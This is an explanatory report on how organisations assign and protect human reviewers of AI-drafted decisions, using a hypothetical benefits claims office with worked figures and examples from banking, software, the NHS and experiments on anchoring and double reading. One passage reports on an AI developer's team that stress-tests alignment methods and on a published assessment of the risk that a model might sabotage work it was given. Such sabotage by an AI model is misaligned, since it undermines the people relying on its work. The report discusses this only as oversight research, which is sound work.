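Banking has developed this kind of role the furthest. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets credit and to estimate how much they could lose, and before the 2008 financial crisis many relied on models that badly underestimated losses under stress. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), responded with guidance that bankers call SR 11-7.

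The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is effective challenge, which it defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) explains the three elements. Incentives are stronger when challengers are separate from the people who built the model, and when pay and company culture support challenge. Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the backing of senior managers.

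The FDIC also explains why a bank can't leave challenging a model to the people who use it. Users tend to question the parts that affect their own results or pay, and are less likely to challenge an outcome that favours them. The same would happen in the claims office, where a budget manager would query awards that looked too generous long before awards that looked too low.

Bank validators test whether a model works as a whole, whereas a claims reviewer mostly judges individual letters. But people need similar conditions to do either job well, and the claims office needs both kinds of check.

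On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, challengers need "appropriate expertise", enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The new trio resembles the old one, although pay and culture have dropped out of the explanation. Most of the important changes lie outside the definition:

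| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates a model | Generally staff who neither build nor use it and have no stake in the result | No set structure; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Which banks | All that the regulators supervise, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
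| Generative and agentic AI | No specific mention | Outside the scope |
| Status | Banks should bring their policies into line | Not enforceable; no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The last row needs a qualification, because regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. The 2011 text was not a law either, but banks had reason to treat it like one. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had concluded that the text was in effect a rule.

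### Arguments over the looser guidance

One argument for the change is that an organisation chart is a poor guide to the quality of a review. A bank could meet the older standard with a separate department that barely understood the bank's models. ProSight, a financial industry association, says that under the new standard banks can defend using outside validators who have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners.

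There is also a case for leaving out generative AI. The regulators say they did so because the technology is new and changing quickly. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) had already warned against assuming that AI is "close enough" to a conventional model, or to ordinary software, to fit an existing risk framework. Even the critic in American Banker accepts that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to large language models was slowing careful projects.

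That critic complains that the regulators removed a framework without replacing it. Many banks have an AI committee, a policy and a list of approved tools, which can give the appearance of control even when no specific person is accountable for any system. The critic ends the article by asking whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human".

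The two sides disagree mainly about who will judge whether a review was rigorous. Anyone can check a reporting line in a few minutes, but judging rigour takes a skilled examiner who can object to a poor review, and the new guidance gives examiners less basis for objecting. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes a related dispute in October 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap other recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder to issue.

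In practice, regulators do pay attention to generative AI. By June 2026 examiners were asking banks about human oversight and "kill switches" for AI, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). In November the OCC published a framework for examiners that covers the systems SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), under the framework a bank's leaders may identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI. This is optional, because the framework sets no enforceable standards. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) discloses that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that "a human", whom it does not name, reviewed, edited and approved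 it.

A claims office has no bank examiner to judge how rigorous its checks are. It would do better to keep the 2011 rule that the checker should have no stake in the result, and add the 2026 emphasis on rigour as a second test.

### Code owners, and what Amazon did or did not require

On GitHub, a service that hosts code, a software team can keep a file that assigns each part of its codebase to an owner. When someone proposes a change to one of those parts, GitHub automatically requests a review from its owner. If the team also turns on a setting that requires owner approval, nobody can merge the change until an owner approves it, and authors can't approve their own changes.

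The software enforces the rule, so it works even when people are busy or forgetful. The rule also assigns responsibility by area of work, so whoever approves a change to the payment code should know that code. But the owner can be a group, and one member's approval is then enough, so a team that lists 20 people as owners is back to using the shared queue. Administrators may also be able to bypass the rule, depending on the settings.

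In March 2026, reporters said that Amazon was adopting a different approach, sign-off by rank. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site within a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. According to Fortune (2026), senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in an email that more senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes. CNBC reported that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

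Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Public evidence doesn't show whether managers planned a rule and dropped it, applied it informally, or never intended a formal requirement. Amazon's cloud division announced a related measure after a separate incident in December 2025. The Stack reports that the division introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems, without specifying who counts as a peer.

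Whatever Amazon decided, rank is a weak basis for choosing reviewers. A senior engineer may know nothing about the part of the system under review, and because there are few senior engineers, they will receive too many requests and develop approval fatigue. Code review of any kind may also miss some mistakes. According to Amazon, in the one AI-related incident an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer who saw only code might not have prevented the mistake, but someone responsible for keeping the wiki accurate might have.

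### Clinical safety officers in the NHS

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) asks for a named professional instead of a senior one. Its DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that a manufacturer must have a clinical safety officer throughout development. *The Clinical Safety Officer*, a guide by the consultancy Safehand, adds that the organisation using the software must have one too. The officer, who must be a registered clinician, makes sure that the organisation has followed a suitable safety process and signs off the resulting documents.

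Having an officer on each side brings together the manufacturer's knowledge of how the software works and ward staff's knowledge of how they will use it. According to the NHS, manufacturers must tell the organisations using their software about any safety measures left to those organisations, which must then assess the measures and put them in place. Knowledge is divided in the same way when a claims office buys AI, so the office could ask its supplier for a written list of the errors that the supplier expects the office's reviewers to catch.

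The standards date from 2009, and thousands of people have trained as clinical safety officers. NHS England credits the standards with helping organisations identify and reduce clinical risks, but gives no figures for the officers' own contribution. It also reports that, in 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported mandatory standards but said that the current ones leave gaps on AI and lack adequate means of enforcement. At present, NHS bodies need only "have regard to" the standards, although recent changes in the law allow future versions to be binding. A public consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

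### Staff who dispute their employer's safety evidence

An AI developer has to judge whether its own model is safe enough to release, and the people who know the model best are the ones who built it. To address this, Anthropic has an alignment stress-testing team, which Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024. Alignment here means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. The team's job is to look for ways the company's alignment methods and tests could fail, and to demonstrate those failures by experiment.

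In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work it was given. Reviews by the stress-testing team and by METR, an outside research organisation, appeared with the report. Both broadly accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, but didn't endorse every step of the argument.

Such a team easily meets the 2011 banking test for competence. Its incentives are more doubtful, because its members work for the company whose plans they might delay, and executives still decide what happens. Publishing the review makes up for some of this, since outsiders can see what the team objected to and ask what the company did about it. An office that can't afford a fully independent reviewer can do something similar on a small scale by sending reviewers' unresolved objections, unedited, to someone outside the department.

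### A register for the claims office

The claims office can combine these models in a reviewer register, a short document that lists who checks what and on which terms. Suppose the riskiest 80 decisions fall into three areas. The random ten go to the reviewer with the smallest of these:

| | Refusals that could cost someone a home | Awards above the set amount | Claims with medical evidence, and the random sample |
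|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a day | 30 | 30 | 20 and 10 |
| Reviewer | Osei | Whitlock | Farrow |
| Deputy | Farrow | Osei | Whitlock |
| Powers | Change or withhold a letter; halt all refusals | Change or withhold a letter; halt all large awards | Change or withhold a letter; halt all medical claims |
| Protected hours a day | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Conflicts of interest | Helped write the refusal template, so Farrow checks changes to it | Rents a flat to a claimant, so Osei checks that claim | None declared |
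| Known error types | Draft overlooks a document that arrived late | Draft counts the whole rent when the applicant rents one room | Draft treats a carer's bedroom as spare |
| Renewal date | 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

A reviewer with stop authority can halt a whole category of letters without first getting permission. This matters when the reviewer finds the same fault three times in a morning and suspects that letters outside the sample have it too.

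The deputy column reveals a shortage of reviewers. If each reviewer is away for 30 of the year's 250 working days, and their absences never overlap, the office will be one reviewer short on 90 days, or more than a third of the year. On those days it can check only 60 letters, because a deputy with 30 letters of her own can't take on 30 more. The office can train a fourth person who normally does other work, or decide in advance which letters wait. For example, when Osei is away, Farrow might check the refusals while the medical claims wait a day. Whichever option the office chooses, the register should state that a letter in these areas does not go out until someone has checked it. Otherwise, letters will go out unchecked when the queue builds up.

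Deputies also need practice. If Osei and Farrow swap areas one day a fortnight, the office loses no reviewing hours, and each may notice errors that the other has come to see as normal.

The list of known error types helps a deputy most, but it can narrow a reviewer's attention. In the process-control experiments described earlier, trainees learned to guard against only the kind of failure they had met. Reviewers should therefore work through the file before consulting the list.

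A fixed renewal date is not enough, because a supplier can change its model between renewals. North Central London ICB's *Digital Clinical Safety Report*, a notice from a local NHS board, recommends that doctors' surgeries review their safety documents at least once a year and whenever the software gains new features or they start using it differently. The claims office could renew an entry early after a new model version or a change in the benefit rules.

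The fraud warnings and the order of the queue do not fit in the table because the office has to test them across many cases. They need a named analyst who does not report to the manager who bought the system. The register should also name that manager as the person who guarantees the reviewers' hours and powers.

### When it is fair to name someone

Naming a reviewer can make it easier to blame a front-line worker for faults beyond their control, which is the danger Green warned of. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it.

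This happened in Arizona in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but federal investigators criticised the company for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Although the driver was at fault, Uber had designed a job that few people could do attentively for long.

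Sterz and colleagues' 2024 paper on effective human oversight offers a way to judge when it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible. As Faas and colleagues summarise it, a person can oversee a system effectively only if they can intervene (causal power) and know enough to recognise a problem (epistemic access). They also need self-control, which fatigue can remove, and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, a reviewer who lacks any of those three cannot oversee the system effectively and should not be blamed.

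Suppose Osei approves a refusal even though a late document in the file showed that the applicant qualified. It is fair to ask her what happened if she could see the document, had ten minutes for the review and could have withheld the letter. If her manager had raised her load to 100 letters that day, the manager should answer for the mistake.

Even under good conditions, at the error and catch rates assumed earlier, Osei will miss errors in 13 or 14 letters a month. Some of those letters could lead to people losing their homes, and her name will be on all of them. Before she accepts the role, the office should agree in writing to attribute misses at this rate to the process rather than to her. It should also let her hand an area back to the manager, in writing, when her hours or powers fall below those promised in the register, and the manager then becomes responsible for it again.

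The NHS takes a similar approach, at least on paper. Safehand stresses that an organisation's top management remains accountable for clinical safety, although people often say that the clinical safety officer is personally accountable. An organisation can reconcile this with American Banker's demand for one accountable human by recording the names of both the reviewer who answers for the care taken over each check and the executive who answers for the system and the conditions of review.

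Self-control is the hardest condition to confirm, because Osei may believe that she is checking as carefully as she did in her first week. An office that has never measured her catch rate can't tell an ordinary miss from neglect, and can't fairly blame her for either.

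## Getting a judgement that is independent of the machine

Osei now has the time and authority to check refusals properly. But when she opens a case, she first sees the AI's draft, which refuses the claim and gives a reason. She reads the file afterwards, so if a landlord's letter is ambiguous, she already has one reading of it in mind.

An office that wants a reviewer's own view can hide the AI's draft until she has formed one, ask a second reviewer, or assign somebody to argue against the draft. Experiments on these methods have had mixed results, which depend on details that an office could easily get wrong.

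### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The case for hiding the draft rests on anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer you see and move too little away from it. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Reviewers have a much better reason to stay close to an AI's draft, because it is usually right, while the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

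In commit-first review, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer and may revise it afterwards. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) lists five controls for nuclear regulators, and the first is to form a view before seeing the AI's output. Stein worries that reviewers who routinely receive AI output first will change how they review, so gradually that they won't notice it themselves.

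People usually cite the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) in favour of this procedure. In it, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right 75% of the time. Its errors came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates on the plate.

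Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced a "cognitive forcing function", an obstacle intended to make people think before accepting an answer. These participants either had to commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI.

| Share of answers about the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
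|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong answer as the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people did much better still with no AI. The result is also weaker evidence for commit-first review than its reputation suggests, because the 27% pools all three obstacles, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that committing first works better than a 30-second delay.

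Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people who met an obstacle were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw its answer immediately. If that five-point loss is real, forcing produces more correct answers only where the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The loss may be chance, since it comes from rounded averages, but it's still a reason to be cautious about forcing in an office where one draft in 20 is wrong, unless missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a good draft.

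Buçinca and colleagues also found that people did worst on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted most. A manager relying on a satisfaction survey could therefore remove the design that was helping people catch errors. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the replacement, from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

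### The heart-sound trial

The main challenge to commit-first review is *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, recorded an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds.

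The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten cases to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that and zero in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

In that last block, the commit-first group got 52% of the answers right and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The commit-first group's initial answers had not become significantly worse over the four blocks, so these doctors often heard the sound correctly and then changed their correct answer to a wrong one.

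This is weaker evidence against the procedure than the two percentages suggest. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the gap from about 2 points in favour of committing first to about 27 points against it. The statistically significant finding is that the difference between the groups changed across the blocks (p = 0.037). Over the whole experiment, the groups did about equally well. An AI that is always wrong is also an unusual test, and because of the mismatched pictures, we can't tell which fault caused the result.

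The trial does show that committing first is not enough to protect a correct answer. Part of the explanation may be that the doctors reasoned sensibly from a false premise. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds, believes the AI is right about 96%, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. The two will disagree on about 27 sounds in 100:

- The AI is right and the doctor wrong on 0.96 × 0.25 = 24%.
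- The doctor is right and the AI wrong on 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%.

The AI should therefore be right in eight out of nine disagreements, so a doctor who believes the 96% figure should accept the AI's answer almost every time, even after recording their own answer first.

The doctors should have noticed a problem from the number of disagreements. With an AI that is always wrong, the same doctor would disagree on seven or eight sounds out of ten instead of two or three. But the doctors seem to have blamed themselves. In the commit-first group, confidence in the initial answers fell although the answers were as good as before. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

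### What could reconcile the two results

The two experiments gave different information to the groups that did not commit to an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues gave their group an explanation along with the AI's suggestion, and that group found the right ingredient in only 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong. With a result that low, almost any obstacle might have improved it. Schlicker and colleagues gave their doctors a single word, "normal" or "abnormal", and the doctors still had to listen to the recording before answering.

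The tasks also differ in what a person can do about a disagreement. Someone who picked the rice and sees that the AI picked the carrots can look at the plate again. A doctor who heard a murmur can only replay the same faint sound, now with more doubt. This suggests that commit-first review helps most when the evidence can settle a disagreement, and least when the reviewer has only an impression to set against the machine's reputation. The results of both experiments fit this idea, though neither tested it.

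When a decision in the claims office depends on a document that arrived late, Osei can check the draft against it. If she has written down "award, because of the letter of 3 March" and the draft refuses the claim, she can reread the letter. Whether two tenants live together as a couple is harder to check, so she may well defer to the draft on that question.

People can also hold their own view too firmly. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists reading heart scans without AI misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases of this valve disease. The AI flagged every severe case, but the misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when the cardiologists had its help. Reviewers trained to defend their first answer could reject a lot of correct advice.

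### Commit-first review in the claims office

The office could decide in advance what happens when the two answers differ. The screen shows Osei the file but hides the AI's draft. She records the outcome, the amount and the document that determined her decision, and the system locks her answer before showing her the draft. If the two agree, the letter goes out. If they differ, she can adopt the draft only if she names the document or rule she overlooked. Otherwise, Farrow sees both answers, without being told which came from the AI, and decides.

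Somebody other than the reviewers should count the disagreements each week. In the heart-sound trial, the recorded first answers contained clear evidence that the AI had failed. The people who gave those answers couldn't see it, but an analyst comparing them with the AI's could have. This may be the best reason to record first answers, because the count is useful even if every reviewer then defers to the AI's draft.

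The procedure makes each check longer. If a check takes 12 minutes instead of ten, Osei can check 25 letters a day instead of 30. If she already catches 80% of errors, she would then have to catch 96% to find as many as before. If she has been relying on the drafts and catches only half, 60% would be enough. The office can't know which applies until it has measured her catch rate. Meanwhile, it can use commit-first review for five randomly chosen letters a day, which would reduce her daily total by one letter, and still get its weekly count of disagreements.

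### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

The order of review matters less if the next screen makes one answer easier to give than the other. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for immigration action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with targets and a backlog will find it easier to accept.

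The Home Office sees the tool differently. It told the Information Commissioner that IPIC applies rules written by Home Office staff, does no profiling and only recommends which case a caseworker should consider next, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). A person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. The guidance encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action, because an official must still enter the action in the main casework system.

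That last step matters because it makes accepting take some work too. The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's explanation, but the dispute was over which documents the department had to publish, so the ruling does not settle whether the reviews are any good. In August 2025 Privacy International formally complained to the same regulator that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review.

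Neither account gives the share of unsuitable recommendations that officials reject, which would show whether the design affects their decisions. But officials don't need a target to prefer the quicker option. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes four extra minutes to explain, the form discourages every rejection.

The simplest approach is to ask people for their reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation. Their reasons for rejecting one help developers find faults. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a case in Virginia where this did not happen. Judges saw a recommendation, based on a risk score, to divert some offenders from prison, but they had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the official guidelines. Following the recommendation and ignoring it both counted as complying, so neither required a reason.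 A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score. The pattern appeared only in the statistics, and the rules gave nobody a way to check a judge's reasons in an individual case.

Lumbroso cautions that the study can't show whether required reasons would have narrowed the gap, and that people can use reasons to rationalise a decision they have already made. A claims reviewer could easily fill the box with "draft is consistent with file". He suggests asking for the condition that would have reversed the decision. For Osei, that might be "refused because savings exceed the limit; would award if the March statement shows the money has gone". A colleague can then check the March statement. If the line takes a minute to write, each reviewer can check 27 letters a day instead of 30.

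### Adding a second reviewer

Many organisations add a second signature after a serious error, but a second crew member made no significant difference in the student flying experiment described earlier (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000). A second pilot also did not solve the problem in the group's follow-up with professional airline pilots in a simulator, reported in 2001.

Dominique Cymek's 2018 study, subtitled "Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye", gives a likely reason. She had people monitor an automated process, either alone or with a partner who had the same duty. Those with a partner checked the automation less, and the pairs did no better than people working alone.

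Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when a group shares the result. It differs from diffusion of responsibility, in which people leave it to others to act. In a 1979 experiment, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked blindfolded people wearing headphones to shout as loudly as they could. People produced 82% as much sound as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% when they believed five others were. Karau and Williams reviewed 78 studies of social loafing in 1993 and found that the effect shrinks or disappears when others can identify each person's contribution.

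Loafing can also be hard to detect if an office logs only which files people open and how long they spend. In 2023 Cymek and two colleagues asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had already inspected. Both groups searched about the same share of the boards and took about the same time. But late in the task, after the robot had done well, the people working with it found an average of 3.3 defects, while those working alone found 4.2.

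Stein lists diffusion of responsibility across the team as one risk of using AI in nuclear safety reviews, even though these reviews have several layers and no acute time pressure. Reviewers at each layer can become less careful because they rely on the other layers.

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 55%, together they catch about 80%, so the office pays two people to catch as many errors as one could catch alone.

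### Why double reading of mammograms does better

Breast screening gives the best evidence that a second person can help. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the blinded form, neither knows what the other decided, and a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements (arbitration). Taylor and Potts combined the research in 2008 and found that, compared with single reading, double reading with arbitration raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of recalling a woman for further tests by 4% to 8%. It is unusual to find more errors with fewer false alarms, and the arbitration probably accounts for the fewer recalls.

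Like a flight crew, the two radiologists are looking for something rare. But each radiologist gives a separate answer on every case, under their own name, so a programme can see how many cancers each one misses. A cockpit crew produces one response between them, so if one pilot looks away and the other acts, the response doesn't show the lapse. The radiologists also examine the image itself, while the crews in the experiments were partly supervising a machine that had usually been right.

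Blinding itself seems to matter. A 2015 Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues found that blinded double reading detected a larger share of cancers than double reading in which the second radiologist knew the first one's opinion. Blinded reading also led to more recalls.

The gain from a second radiologist is still much smaller than it would be if the two readers' misses were unrelated. If one radiologist finds 80% of cancers, finding 8% more brings the total to about 86%, compared with 96% if the misses were unrelated. Two people with the same training, looking at the same picture, tend to miss the same difficult cases.

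Giving both readers the same AI score would make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% correct to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong. Two such readers with unrelated mistakes would both be wrong about 4% of the time at 81.3% accuracy, and about 57% of the time at 24.8%. The size of the drop won't carry over to practice, because the study's AI suggestions were simulated and wrong more often than a good product's would be, but two reviewers who have read the same AI draft still aren't giving independent opinions.

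A countersignature on Osei's decision is therefore probably worth little to the claims office. For a second reading to be useful, Farrow would decide the case from the file without seeing the draft or Osei's answer, and Whitlock would settle any disagreement. Neither reviewer should know which letters the other will also read, so that neither can relax and rely on the other to catch mistakes.

Even a fully independent second reading takes ten minutes that the office could spend on other work. About 11% of the riskiest 80 drafts are wrong, and one check at the assumed 80% catch rate leaves just over 2% wrong. A second reading would then find about 1.8 errors per 100 letters, while a first check of letters that would otherwise go out unread would find about 2.2. If all errors did equal harm, the office should therefore read more letters once before it reads any twice. But a wrongful refusal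 that leads to an eviction is easily harmful enough to justify a second reading of some letters before a first reading of others.

### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

Two reviewers who agree may still have overlooked the same objection. The traditional remedy is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option whatever they privately think. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on this technique, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they received a critique as well as an expert's recommendation than when they received only the recommendation. The evidence was less favourable to dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate method in which the critic must also present a full alternative plan.

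A 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers is usually cited as evidence against relying on an assigned devil's advocate. It compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups in which somebody played devil's advocate. The other members produced more and better solutions when the dissent was real, even compared with groups whose devil's advocate was known to hold the view they argued. Being assigned the role seems to have weakened the argument, perhaps because everyone knows the advocate will stop when the exercise ends. In related work, Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate can prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

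The two findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, and Nemeth compared an assigned critic with someone who really disagreed. An office should therefore look for real disagreement before it assigns the role. Commit-first review helps because it records who would have decided differently. For example, if the office is considering letting the AI handle claims from self-employed people without a check, each reviewer can write down a view before the meeting. Anyone who wrote "no" speaks first. The chair needs to appoint a critic only if nobody wrote "no", and that person should get time beforehand to look for bad drafts in the files.

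When all three reviewers meet for an hour, the office checks 18 fewer letters. That is too great a loss for a single claim of ordinary difficulty, but a small one for a rule that will decide thousands of claims.

### A language model as the critic

A language model can produce objections at almost no cost and without anyone risking their career. In 2024, Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin tested a language model as devil's advocate in groups that made decisions with the help of an AI's recommendations. It challenged either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. The versions that argued against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups to follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. They usually added little to participants' reported workload. Participants preferred a devil's advocate they could talk to over one that delivered a fixed objection.

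In another experiment from 2024, by Khan and colleagues, two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story, and people who had not read the story chose between the answers. A program marked which of the models' quotations really came from the story. Readers of these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the debate nor the story. Much of that gain must come from the quotations, which gave readers information they otherwise lacked. Osei has the whole file, so she should expect to gain less.

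The models in both experiments are now old, and current ones argue far better. This makes a critic more useful for catching wrong drafts, but also more likely to mislead reviewers about correct ones. If 5% of drafts are wrong and the critic objects to every draft, 19 in 20 of its objections will be to correct decisions. Reviewers will either learn to skip the objections, as operators do with a bad alarm, or abandon good decisions because the objections are fluent. A critic built on the same model as the drafting system may also misread a tenancy agreement in the same way.

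Both problems are smaller if the critic has to cite specific evidence. Lumbroso cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Sources they could check and inconsistencies they could notice helped people tell the two apart. The claims office could therefore instruct the critic to name a document and page that conflict with the draft, and to produce nothing if it finds none. Osei would see the critic's objection only after recording her own answer, because seeing it at the start would also anchor her judgement.

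The costs below use the claims office's figures, with ten minutes for an ordinary check:

| Procedure | Cost | Worth it when | Poor value when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-first review of five random letters a day | One letter fewer per reviewer | Someone outside the review team counts the disagreements | Nobody looks at the first answers |
| Commit-first review of every letter | Five letters fewer per reviewer | Documents can settle a disagreement, and reviewers now miss many errors | The decision rests on an impression, or reviewers already catch most errors |
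| A reason for every decision, including acceptances | Three letters fewer per reviewer | The form now asks for reasons only when people reject a draft | Nobody ever tests the reasons against the file |
| Countersignature by a colleague who sees the draft and the first decision | Up to ten minutes a letter | The law or a contract demands it | The office is counting on it to find errors |
| Separate second reading with the draft hidden | At least ten minutes a letter, plus time to settle disagreements | An error could cost someone their home | Errors are easy to put right and riskier letters still go out unread |
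| Assigned devil's advocate in a meeting | 18 letters for an hour with three reviewers | The decision sets a rule for many cases and everyone agrees | Somebody in the office already disagrees and would say so if asked |
| Language model as critic | A minute or two of reading for each objection | It objects only when it can cite a conflicting document | It objects to every draft |

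## Raising a concern and getting it resolved

A reviewer who has formed her own view of a case can correct the AI's letter. If the AI is going to repeat the mistake, someone also has to change the system, and reviewers rarely have the power to do that. They need escalation, which means passing a concern to someone who can settle it, under stated rules and time limits.

Most organisations already have some way to report problems, such as an inbox, a hotline or a manager with an open-door policy, but often nobody is required to decide what to do about a report. A reviewer who reports a fault and hears nothing can't tell whether the organisation is fixing it, has rejected her view or never read the message. After a few unanswered reports, she will probably stop making them.

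### A procedure in nine steps

| Step | Rule in the claims office | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reviewer must raise a concern after correcting the same kind of error three times in five working days, or once if it could cost someone a home | Reviewers correct the same fault for months, because each correction seems too small to report |
| Recipient | A named analyst who doesn't report to the manager who bought the system | The concern goes to an inbox nobody reads, or to the person it embarrasses |
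| Hold | The reviewer can stop the affected letters at once, and the analyst narrows the hold the same day | Wrong letters go out while people discuss the problem |
| Time limits | Acknowledgement in two working hours, a decision in two working days | Delay has the same effect as refusal, but nobody has to defend it |
| Decision | The benefits manager, who can change how the office uses the system | A meeting "notes" the concern and everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with it |
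| Written reasons | Half a page with the decision, the evidence and what would change it | The reviewer can't see whether the manager misunderstood her |
| Appeal | The head of internal audit, who decides in two working days | The manager who bought the system has the last word on whether it is faulty |
| Reply | The analyst tells the reviewer the outcome, including when the answer is no | People conclude that reporting is pointless |
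| Change | A named person makes the change, tests it on past cases and corrects letters already sent | The office closes the concern and the error comes back |

Reviewers must raise a concern when the trigger is met, and may raise anything smaller that worries them. The threshold of three is a compromise. Farrow checks 100 claims with medical evidence a week and, at the error and catch rates assumed earlier, corrects about nine. If those nine fall at random among 20 equally common kinds of error, the chance that some kind appears at least three times in a given week is about one in five. With a threshold of two, the chance would be about four in five, and the analyst would be investigating coincidences most weeks.

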